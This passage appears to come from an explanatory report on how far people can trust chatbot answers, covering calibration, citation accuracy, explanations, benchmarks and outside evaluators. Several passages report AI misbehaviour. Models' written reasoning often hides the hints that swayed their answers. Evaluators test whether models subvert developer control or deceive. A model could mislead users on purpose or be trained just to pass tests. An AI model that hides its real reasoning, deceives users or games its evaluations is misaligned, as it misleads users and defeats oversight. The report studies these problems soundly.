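If an AI is always overconfident, its users might learn to discount what it tells them. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people. In each of 50 trials, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots. An AI then claimed that one colour had the most dots, giving its confidence to the nearest 10%, and participants judged whether it was right. There were actually equal numbers of each colour, so participants could beat chance only by learning what the confidence scores meant. They found out immediately after each trial whether they had judged correctly, and earned a cent if they had.

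The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four AIs, all of which were right half the time.

| AI's confidence | Best rule for participants | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accept above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Accept above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Accept above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Accept below 50% | 42% | 69% |

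People using the overconfident AI initially accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten trials, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and still accepted 92% of its correct answers.

Li and Steyvers describe how participants interpreted the scores with an equation in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = *b* + *w* × log-odds of the AI's confidence

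Here *b* is baseline trust, and *w* is sensitivity to the AI's confidence. A person who takes the scores at face value has a *b* of 0 and a *w* of 1. Confidence of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, or log-odds of 0, so at that level only *b* matters. Participants started with an average *b* of about 0.6, so they thought the AI was about 65% likely to be right when it gave 50% confidence. With the overconfident AI, *b* fell to −1.9 and *w* rose from about 0.6 to 2.8. These averages imply that, by the end, people took 50% confidence to mean the AI was about 13% likely to be right, and 80% to mean about 88%.

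The model uses the Rescorla–Wagner learning rule from research on conditioning. After each trial, the person's error is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) minus the accuracy they had expected. Then *b* changes by a learning rate times the error, and *w* changes by a second learning rate times the error times the log-odds of the AI's confidence.

Suppose someone with a *b* of 0.6 and a *w* of 0.7 sees the AI give a wrong answer with 90% confidence. They had expected it to be right with a probability of 0.89, so the error is −0.89. The average learning rates for wrong answers from the overconfident AI were 0.46 for *b* and 0.05 for *w*, so *b* falls to 0.19 and *w* to 0.60. The next time the AI gives 90% confidence, the person will expect it to be right with a probability of 0.82. With these rules, the model matched 75% of participants' individual judgments.

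Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people were still right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. Those who learned had an average *w* of −2.15 by the end, so they trusted the AI more when its confidence was low. The others, whose *w* had fallen to about zero, had stopped believing the scores but had not worked out that they could reverse them.

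The experiment shows that people can correct for a consistent bias, but users of AI answers seldom have such favorable conditions. Participants got immediate feedback on every trial, while chatbot users often never find out whether an answer was right. The confidence scores were also unusually informative. Their calculated AUC was about 0.99 in the three groups without reversed confidence, far above the 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on the geometry problems. With enough feedback, a user of GPT-5.6 Sol could learn to treat a stated 98% as 83%, but would still not know which answers to doubt, because the scores don't vary. A new version of the chatbot could also make the correction out of date.

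### What a usable confidence signal would need

Stated confidence must first separate answers that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong, since a company can correct consistent overconfidence or underconfidence before users see the number. If answers given with 98% confidence are right 83% of the time on some kind of question, the chatbot can display 83% instead. To do this, the company has to measure accuracy on that kind of question, and measure it again whenever the model changes. Publishing accuracy for each band of confidence would let others check the correction and compare one company's 90% with another's. In conversation, the chatbot's wording should match the corrected number, and doubtful answers shouldn't come with long explanations that make them seem more credible.

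The chatbot should decline to answer when its confidence is below some threshold. The right threshold depends on the stakes, so users should be able to set it. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold should be 75%. But a threshold works properly only if the confidence is calibrated. With a 75% threshold, the invented chatbot in the first table would decline the 20 questions on which its confidence was 60%, which would avoid 10 errors but also lose 10 right answers. It would still answer the 30 questions on which its confidence was 80%, although only 21 of those answers would be right. The 9 errors would do as much harm as 27 right answers would do good, so users would be better off if it declined those questions too.

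A refusal can leave people better off even when they know little. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people did far worse with the AI than without it, so an AI that declined to answer would probably have done much less harm. But users need to know why a chatbot has declined. In the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, most refusals to look up a word in a well-known book were about copyright, so users couldn't tell from them whether the model could have supplied the right word.

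## Sources, explanations and the means to check an answer

A confidence score can warn a user that an answer is doubtful, but it doesn't help the user find the mistake. Sources and explanations can, if they give the user something to check. They also make an answer look more trustworthy, even to people who check nothing.

### Authority, links and support

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how soon a landlord must return a deposit, and it answers "within 30 days, according to official guidance". The answer mentions an authority but doesn't identify a source the tenant can check. A link to the city's housing website would give the tenant a page to read, but it would support the answer only if that page states the 30-day limit.

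Biswas and Lin studied how often chatbots mention an authority and how often they give a link. They used 489,283 exchanges, each made up of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of them, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. Of these answers, 31.9% invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Software identified the mentions of authority, and a small audit suggests that about a third of its detections were wrong. After correcting for this, mentions of authority were still about 16 times as common as web addresses.

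Users probably saw sources with more of the answers than the records include, because saved copies of conversations can lose their links. In the records from Perplexity, an AI search engine, 39.8% of the answers with citation-like wording had no link or other source attached. The conversations date from 2025 or earlier.

Users questioned 28.7% of the answers overall. They questioned answers containing a web address more often, perhaps because sceptical users are more likely to ask for links. The logs don't record clicks, so someone who opened a link, found that it supported the answer and moved on would count as accepting the answer, just like someone who never opened it. The logs also leave out answers that got no reply.

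Even a link that supports the claim can mislead if the page is wrong. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, describes a test by the podcast host Thomas Germain. He published a blog post saying he had won a hot-dog-eating championship that didn't exist. A day later, Google listed him first among tech journalists known for eating hot dogs and cited the victory described in his post.

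### How often cited pages support the answer

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026 and examined the AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google often places above its search results. They split the summaries into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. The pages conflicted with about 4% of the claims, and the text the researchers could retrieve did not address another 7%. The cited sites were more credible on average than the other first-page results, but a site's credibility had little to do with whether it supported the claim.

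The failure rate was higher for specialist questions. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with web search on 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange forums on subjects such as medicine, law and programming. Of the 761,495 citations that could be evaluated, 30.6% misrepresented the linked page. A Claude Haiku model had the lowest rate of misrepresentation, 12.3%, but 30.1% of its citations led to unsuitable kinds of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources for 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented the page in 42.3%.

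Long research reports did even worse. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. A user who opened a link only to see whether it looked relevant would miss many unsupported claims.

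More searching lowered the share of claims that were supported. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4.

These failure rates are uncertain. Seo and colleagues used an AI to judge whether pages supported claims, as did Onweller and colleagues, though both teams compared samples of the AI's judgments with people's. Onweller and colleagues also treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, though it may have applied to only some of them.

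*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that, in tests of commercial models and research agents, 3–13% of the cited web addresses had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, and probably never existed. A link that leads nowhere is the easiest failure for a user to notice. It takes much longer to read a relevant page and realise that it doesn't contain the claim.

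An AI's answer can be correct even when the sources it links to do not fully support it. The AI start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google upgraded the model behind them. The Star reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%. By these figures, the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. Google objected that the test questions contained errors and did not resemble real searches.

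A chatbot that cites sources often is not necessarily accurate. When Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots on the news, Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of its answers, but got 93.7% of the questions right. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and got 85.0% of the questions right.

### What citations do to trust

Citations can raise trust in an AI's answer even when they are invalid. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans AI-generated answers from Google to questions such as how often adults need vaccines. On average, people trusted answers with references more and were more willing to share them. Made-up or broken references raised trust as much as valid ones. References also led people to click more and spend longer on the answers, but evidently not enough to tell valid references from invalid ones.

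*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people asked ChatGPT their own questions and got answers with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links chosen at random from those for other people's questions. These links still raised trust, but less than relevant ones did, perhaps because some of the addresses were obviously unrelated to the question. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants could see a link's address by moving the mouse over its number, but did so for only 9.8% of the answers with citations. Those who looked trusted the answers less, but they may have looked because they already had doubts.

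People's choices between chatbot answers show a similar pattern. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes in which users compared two answers from chatbots that could search the web. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations. In a sample of 800 conversations, irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with users' preferences as supporting ones. Other differences between the answers may partly explain these associations.

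Experts who can open the sources seem less impressed by the number of citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons that 102 researchers made between scientific answers. The researchers were 3.5 percentage points less likely to prefer an answer with one standard deviation more citations, but 1.8 points more likely to prefer one with more varied citations.

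Four AI judges that could not open the sources favoured varied citations more strongly, by 5 to 8 points. Developers use such judges to train chatbots, so a chatbot could learn from this preference to cite a wider range of sources, whether or not they support its claims.

### When an explanation helps

Chatbots usually give reasons with their answers, which can persuade people without helping them. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested AI explanations on people judging whether reviews were positive and answering law school admission questions. The explanations made people working with the AI more likely to accept its answer, whether it was right or wrong, but did not make them more accurate.

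In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that explanations reduce overreliance when they make an answer easier to check. They had people solve mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. In a hard maze, following a highlighted route takes much less effort than finding one, and people who saw the AI's route accepted fewer of its wrong answers. In an easy maze, which people could solve quickly on their own, seeing the route made little difference. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they had more money at stake.

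A good test of an explanation is therefore whether it makes an error easier to find. Suppose Grok had said that the Boston clip was old because the crowd looked typical of 2017. That might have persuaded more readers, but it would have given them nothing to check. If Grok had named a particular 2017 broadcast as the source, readers could have looked for it and found that it didn't exist. Under the checking rule, cutting the cost of a check from $5 to 50 cents makes the check worthwhile at a tenth of the stakes.

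Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared the effects of explanations and sources. They gave 308 people difficult questions along with right or wrong answers, which they had prepared with real chatbots but attributed to a fictional AI. Each answer came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. Explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

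This seems to conflict with Li and Aral's finding that bad references raise trust as much as good ones, but the tasks differed. Li and Aral asked people how much they trusted an answer, while Kim and colleagues asked them to answer a question correctly, which gave them more reason to open the sources. In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues found that people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when the sources contained helpful information.

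People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. For example, a chatbot might say that Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics three times and Tokyo twice, then conclude that Tokyo has hosted them more often. Readers can spot the contradiction without knowing anything about the Olympics. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so the result may depend on those particular questions. Checking for contradictions would also have missed the errors in the other nine.

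### Why displayed reasoning can mislead

Many chatbots write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and some show it to the user. This text may not fully record how the model reached its answer. The model produces each word through a huge number of calculations that the text doesn't show. The written steps can affect the answer, because the model uses them to produce the words that follow, but other influences may never appear in them. Some companies also show users only a summary of the reasoning.

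In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They added hints to questions, such as a note suggesting a particular answer. In cases where the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The reasoning of newer models may include more of what influenced their answers, but a user still can't tell from the text alone whether something is missing.

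Citations can mislead in the same way. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a study in which van Dort and Heuss examined the inner workings of a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether its statement had come from the cited passage. A correctly formatted citation may therefore point to a passage that the model did not use in its answer.

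Users can still check displayed reasoning as an argument. If every step of a calculation is right, so is the result, however the model arrived at it. The displayed reasoning is weaker evidence of what the model did, such as whether it ran a search. A log that other software recorded automatically would be better evidence.

### Getting people to check

Below each AI Overview, Google prints a reminder that AI can make mistakes and that users should double-check. Such reminders may have little effect. For *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (2026), Knor, Reiss and colleagues asked 1,417 people in Germany which AI answers about the 2024 European elections they would verify. Neither disclaimers nor cited sources clearly made people more likely to verify an answer, and highly credible sources made them less likely to. People were more likely to check answers they already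 doubted, so they may miss an error that sounds plausible and comes with a link to a respected site.

Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, compared a warning with more active ways of checking. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose one of several sample questions, and the assistant gave a false answer. One of these answers was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. The assistant's style was highly conversational for some participants and less so for others. The researchers also randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions:

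- no way to verify the answer;
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong;
- a button that participants could click to check whether evidence supported the answer;
- a similar button that they had to click before continuing.

People trusted the assistant more when it was more conversational, though a conversational style doesn't make an assistant any more likely to be right about cancer. Liao and Sundar explain the added trust by what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgments and can't detect emotions. A conversational style made people less likely to think of the assistant this way.

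McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026), an article from Penn State University, reports that the warning icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among participants who clicked a button. When clicking was optional, nearly half of participants clicked. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people checked only 9.8% of answers, but they had ten answers to check instead of one.

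Participants who chose to click may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the button may not explain all of the difference. A bigger limitation is that all the answers were false. A button that lowered trust in right and wrong answers equally would have produced the same result, so the experiment can't show whether checking helped people tell them apart. The check also has to be good at finding errors. A button that only asked the same model again might confirm the mistake.

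The compulsory button is similar to *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a task so that people have to stop and think before accepting an answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three such designs on 199 people, who used an AI to choose healthier ingredients for meals. One design made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third made them click to request it. People followed fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation. However, they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

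When errors are rare, this effort is large for each error caught. Suppose a chatbot gives 500 answers, 10 of them wrong, and requires the user to spend 30 seconds checking each answer. The user will spend more than four hours checking, which is 25 minutes per error even if the checks catch all 10. It makes more sense to require a check only when an error would have serious consequences or the answer is especially doubtful. Companies may be reluctant to do even that if users dislike it.

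### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, an answer can come with a check that leaves very little room for error. An AI can write a theorem and its proof in the language of a *proof checker*, such as Lean. Lean's core is a small program called the kernel, which tests whether each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. Readers don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, only the kernel, which other people have examined and anyone can run.

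In an early example from 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by writing proofs in Lean. DeepMind said that some problems took it up to three days. Because Lean checks the finished proofs, people can know they are valid without following AlphaProof's long search.

Readers still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and a mistake in the translation could have left AlphaProof with a different problem to solve. Readers can also assume that a theorem covers more than it does. Suppose an AI proves that a program for sorting lists always finishes. Someone who saw only a headline might think it had also proved that the lists come out in the right order.

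Small details of the formal language can also change what a statement means. In Lean, 3 minus 5 equals 0 if the author declares the numbers as natural numbers, which can't be negative. An author who forgets this may write a statement that is much easier to prove than the intended one, and the kernel will accept a valid proof of it. But the statement and its definitions are often much shorter than the proof, so checking them is usually less work than checking the proof as well.

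Most questions can't be checked this way because their answers don't follow from axioms and definitions. No proof can establish when somebody filmed a video. A program could confirm that if the Boston clip appeared in a 2017 broadcast, it was not from a protest in 2025, but somebody would still have to find out whether it was broadcast that year. Other questions, such as whether a politician "misled" voters, depend on words with no agreed formal definition.

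Programs can check parts of an ordinary answer, such as whether a link works, whether a quotation appears word for word on the linked page and whether the figures add up. Checking whether the quoted passage supports the claim is harder to automate, and establishing that the page is right is harder still.

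## Track records, outside evaluation and conflicts of interest

When users can't check an answer, they have to judge the source that gave it. In a 2001 article, *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can do this when two experts disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
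- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of their expertise, including formal qualifications;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

Bell notes that Rico Hauswald has raised the same problem for someone choosing between two AIs. Users can look for the same kinds of evidence when comparing AIs, but an AI can argue well for almost anything, and several AIs may agree because they make the same mistake.

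### Arguments on both sides

Laypeople often can't tell whether an expert's premises are true. Goldman suggested that they can still notice which expert answers the other's objections better, and treat this as indirect evidence of knowledge. Jones and colleagues found that chatbots can be about as persuasive when they are wrong as when they are right, so the method works less well with them. A user can test a chatbot's argument by opening a new conversation and asking for the best case for the opposite answer. If that case is just as convincing, neither argument should change the user's mind much.

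Hearing AI models argue for opposing answers can help people choose the right one when the arguments contain something they can check. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the human judges hadn't read. The models could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges could spot invented ones. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw neither the story nor a debate.

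### When AIs agree

Goldman argued that a second expert's agreement is evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A guru's devoted followers accept whatever the guru says, so the agreement of even a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word.

Two AIs are usually more independent of each other than a guru's followers are, but less so than independent experts. Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. The table compares the case where their errors are independent with the case where their errors mostly overlap.

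| | Independent errors | Both wrong on 8 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 88 |
| Only one right | 18 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 8 |
| Chance they are right when they agree | 98.8% | 91.7% |
| Errors by the first model that the second contradicts | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

When two models are each right 90% of the time but make mostly the same mistakes, an answer they agree on is barely more likely to be right than an answer from either one alone. Asking the second model is also a poor way to catch the first one's mistakes, since it repeats eight out of ten of them.

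Measurements suggest that real models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues also reported in 2025 that as models improved, their mistakes were becoming more alike. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies, so today's figures may differ.

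Agreement is somewhat better evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose the two models with overlapping errors answer multiple-choice questions, and when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They will then agree on a wrong answer 4.8 times in 100, instead of 8 with yes-or-no questions, and their shared answers will be right 94.8% of the time. It is therefore better to ask two chatbots "What year is this clip from?" than "Is this clip old?"

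Chatbots can also make the same error because they draw on the same web pages or social media posts. That may have happened in 2025, when Grok and Perplexity's chatbot both wrongly confirmed a rumour about Chinese military planes, as Arab News reported. For an independent check, users need a source that works differently, such as a reverse image search or a reporter who was there.

### How long a track record has to be

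Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best evidence of an expert's trustworthiness. Laypeople can't judge an astronomer's calculations, but if the astronomer predicts an eclipse over their city on a certain date, they can go outside and look. After enough correct predictions, they have good reason to trust the astronomer's predictions that they can't check.

A track record has to be long to support a claim of very high accuracy. If a chatbot is wrong on 1% of questions, the chance that 300 randomly chosen answers contain no errors is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So a user who checks 300 randomly chosen answers and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. If one answer is wrong, the user needs to check 473 in total to say the same. The cook who tried forty roasting times without a failure can rule out only error rates above about 7%.

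Comparing two good chatbots takes even more work. If one is right 97% of the time and the other 95%, a tester who gives each a separate set of questions needs about 1,500 questions per chatbot for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few users could do this themselves, so most depend on published results from *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions that testers put to many models.

### Why benchmark scores may not apply

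A benchmark score measures accuracy on the benchmark's mix of questions. Suppose a chatbot is right on 97% of easy questions and 62% of hard ones. It will score 90% on a benchmark where 80% of the questions are easy. But if 80% of a user's questions are hard, it will be right on only 69% of that user's questions. A user who relies on the benchmark score will then trust the chatbot far too much, even though the score is correct.

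Scores also depend on the format of the test. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, chatbots did worse when they had to write their own answers. Some benchmark questions end up in the text that models learn from, and developers may train a model on similar questions because a high score is good publicity. The score can then rise by more than the model's accuracy on other questions.

A track record can also stop being a reliable guide when the company updates the model. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In their first test, which used only prime numbers, accuracy at identifying primes fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the newer version had mostly switched from calling numbers prime to calling them composite, and that neither version was much good at telling the two apart. On a revised test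 that included composite numbers, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The original test exaggerated the change, but a user relying on the model's good record from March would still have been misled in June.

Companies can also change a chatbot's search tool or hidden instructions without changing the model's name. A record is therefore most useful when it gives the date, version and tools used, and when testers repeat the measurement regularly.

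### Forecasting as a public record

Forecasting contests provide some of the best public track records for AI. Forecasters commit to probabilities before anyone knows the outcome, so a model can't have learned the answer in training. People can also forecast the same events. Since 2024, the forecasting platform Metaculus has compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots. The bots trailed by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, with no clear trend in between. The scoring is logarithmic, so a 20-point gap is roughly the difference between the bots giving a 50% chance to what later happened and the professionals giving it 61%.

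Metaculus found professional forecasters only narrowly ahead in spring 2026, when 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. If the margin of error was about as wide as in the second quarter of 2025, nearly 9 points either way, that lead is little reason to prefer the professionals.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different contest. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good forecasting records. But some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where a model can do well by staying close to the market price, so parity on ForecastBench is weaker evidence that AI can match superforecasters without access to market prices.

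These results show that an old record can understate or overstate how reliable an AI is now. Someone still relying on the 2025 results in summer 2026 would have trusted the bots too little. The bots were also built for forecasting, often with their own search tools and instructions, so an ordinary chatbot that uses the same model may do worse. Skill at predicting elections is also little evidence that an AI can work out when a video was filmed.

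### System cards and outside evaluators

Doctors and engineers earn licenses, which Goldman counted as appraisals by other experts. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is often a *system card*, a report that the developer publishes with a new model. System cards can exceed 100 pages and deal mainly with dangerous abilities, misbehavior and safeguards, though some also include accuracy results. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, the reasoning version's factual claims contained errors 65% less often than those of o3, an earlier model. The test questions were representative of real conversations, which makes the test unusually relevant to users, but OpenAI was evaluating its own product.

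Outside evaluators gained much more access in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's publications, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require redactions of some sensitive findings.

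OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms of their pilots.

| Evaluator | Access | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Risks from Anthropic's models and research | Anthropic can require some redactions |
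| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within agreed limits | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

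OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. For example, Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

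None of these projects is designed to measure how often a chatbot's everyday answers are right. Research on deception is relevant to trust because a deceptive model could mislead users on purpose. But a model could pass all of these assessments and still make unintentional mistakes, such as giving the wrong date for a video.

### What a favourable report is worth

An evaluator's approval is informative only if the evaluator would have objected to a worse model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July, but thought they could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold by then. Because METR was willing to disagree publicly on this point, its agreement is better evidence than agreement from an evaluator that never disagrees.

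Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't tell whether another expert would have reached the same conclusions. METR was at least able to disclose that there were redactions and describe which ones mattered.

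A committee of the British Parliament later asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the head of Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied that the company could not provide the unredacted report because it contained commercially sensitive information that could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". For now, the committee has to rely on METR's account of what the redacted evidence shows.

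Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that, in addition to the problem of access, companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify or refute. They publish scores on tests of a model's behavior, but it is hard to know whether training has simply taught the model to do well on those tests.

The accuracy of ordinary answers is much easier to audit. Suzgun and colleagues and Full Fact found errors by asking chatbots questions, without access to any company's internal information. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Outsiders already have most of the access they need to check accuracy. They mainly lack the money to keep testing each new version and a way to show users the results.

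The amount of testing needed is manageable. To estimate an accuracy of about 90% to within 5 points, a tester needs around 140 graded answers. Covering twenty kinds of question would take about 2,800 answers for each version of a chatbot. The chatbot could then show the relevant figure beside an answer, such as "recently dated 62 of 100 new videos correctly", so that a user could start from that figure without reading a report.

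Existing certificates don't establish how accurate a chatbot is. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, so a company can earn the certificate without proving that its chatbot reaches any particular level of accuracy. The EU's AI Act requires the instructions for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to state how accurate those systems are, but a general-purpose chatbot used to check the news isn't usually in that category.

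### Who pays the evaluator

An evaluator that depends on a company for income has a reason to go easy on it. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how much this matters in a field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, reported in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

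The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the payment alone. AI evaluators also work in public and have reputations to protect. But the results are a good reason to ask who chooses and pays the evaluators. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

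Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a relationship that is harder to assess. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in their trusting the technology. The announcement acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or report.

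### Owners, advertisers and hidden instructions

The companies that run chatbots have their own interests and can change what their chatbots say. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in replies about unrelated subjects. Arab News reported that Grok's developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, blamed an "unauthorized modification", and that Musk had promoted similar claims. Musk has also publicly attacked Grok's choice of sources, after it cited Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog he has sued.

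After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's question. Publication makes some kinds of interference easier to spot, but training can give a chatbot habits that its instructions don't mention, and outsiders can't easily confirm that the published instructions are the ones in use. In July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The steps it displayed included a search for Musk's posts on the subject, although Willison found no instruction in the system prompt to look for them.

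Advertising gives companies another reason to influence answers. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test adverts in ChatGPT and promised that they would not affect its answers. Users can't see whether a company has kept such a promise, even if its adverts are labelled. To test what might happen without that promise, Brian Tang and colleagues had 179 people use a chatbot that could work product adverts into its replies. Participants struggled to notice the adverts and preferred replies that contained hidden ones.

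A good general track record offers little protection against commercial influence on an AI's answers. If a company alters the answers to one question in 1,000 to please a sponsor, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, which most tests would miss. Testers have to look at subjects in which the company has a stake, such as its products, owners, rivals and advertisers. They can put the same questions to chatbots from companies with different interests and compare the answers. They can also change only the brand name in a question and see whether the answer changes.

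Users can also give more weight to answers that go against the interests of the AI's owner. Suppose a company's chatbot describes 95% of the company's safe products as safe, but also 60% of its unsafe ones. An answer of "safe" then multiplies the odds that a product is safe by only about 1.6, while an answer of "unsafe" multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by 8. By the same reasoning, Grok's answers are more convincing when they contradict Musk than when they support him, at least on subjects he cares about.

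### What outsiders could verify

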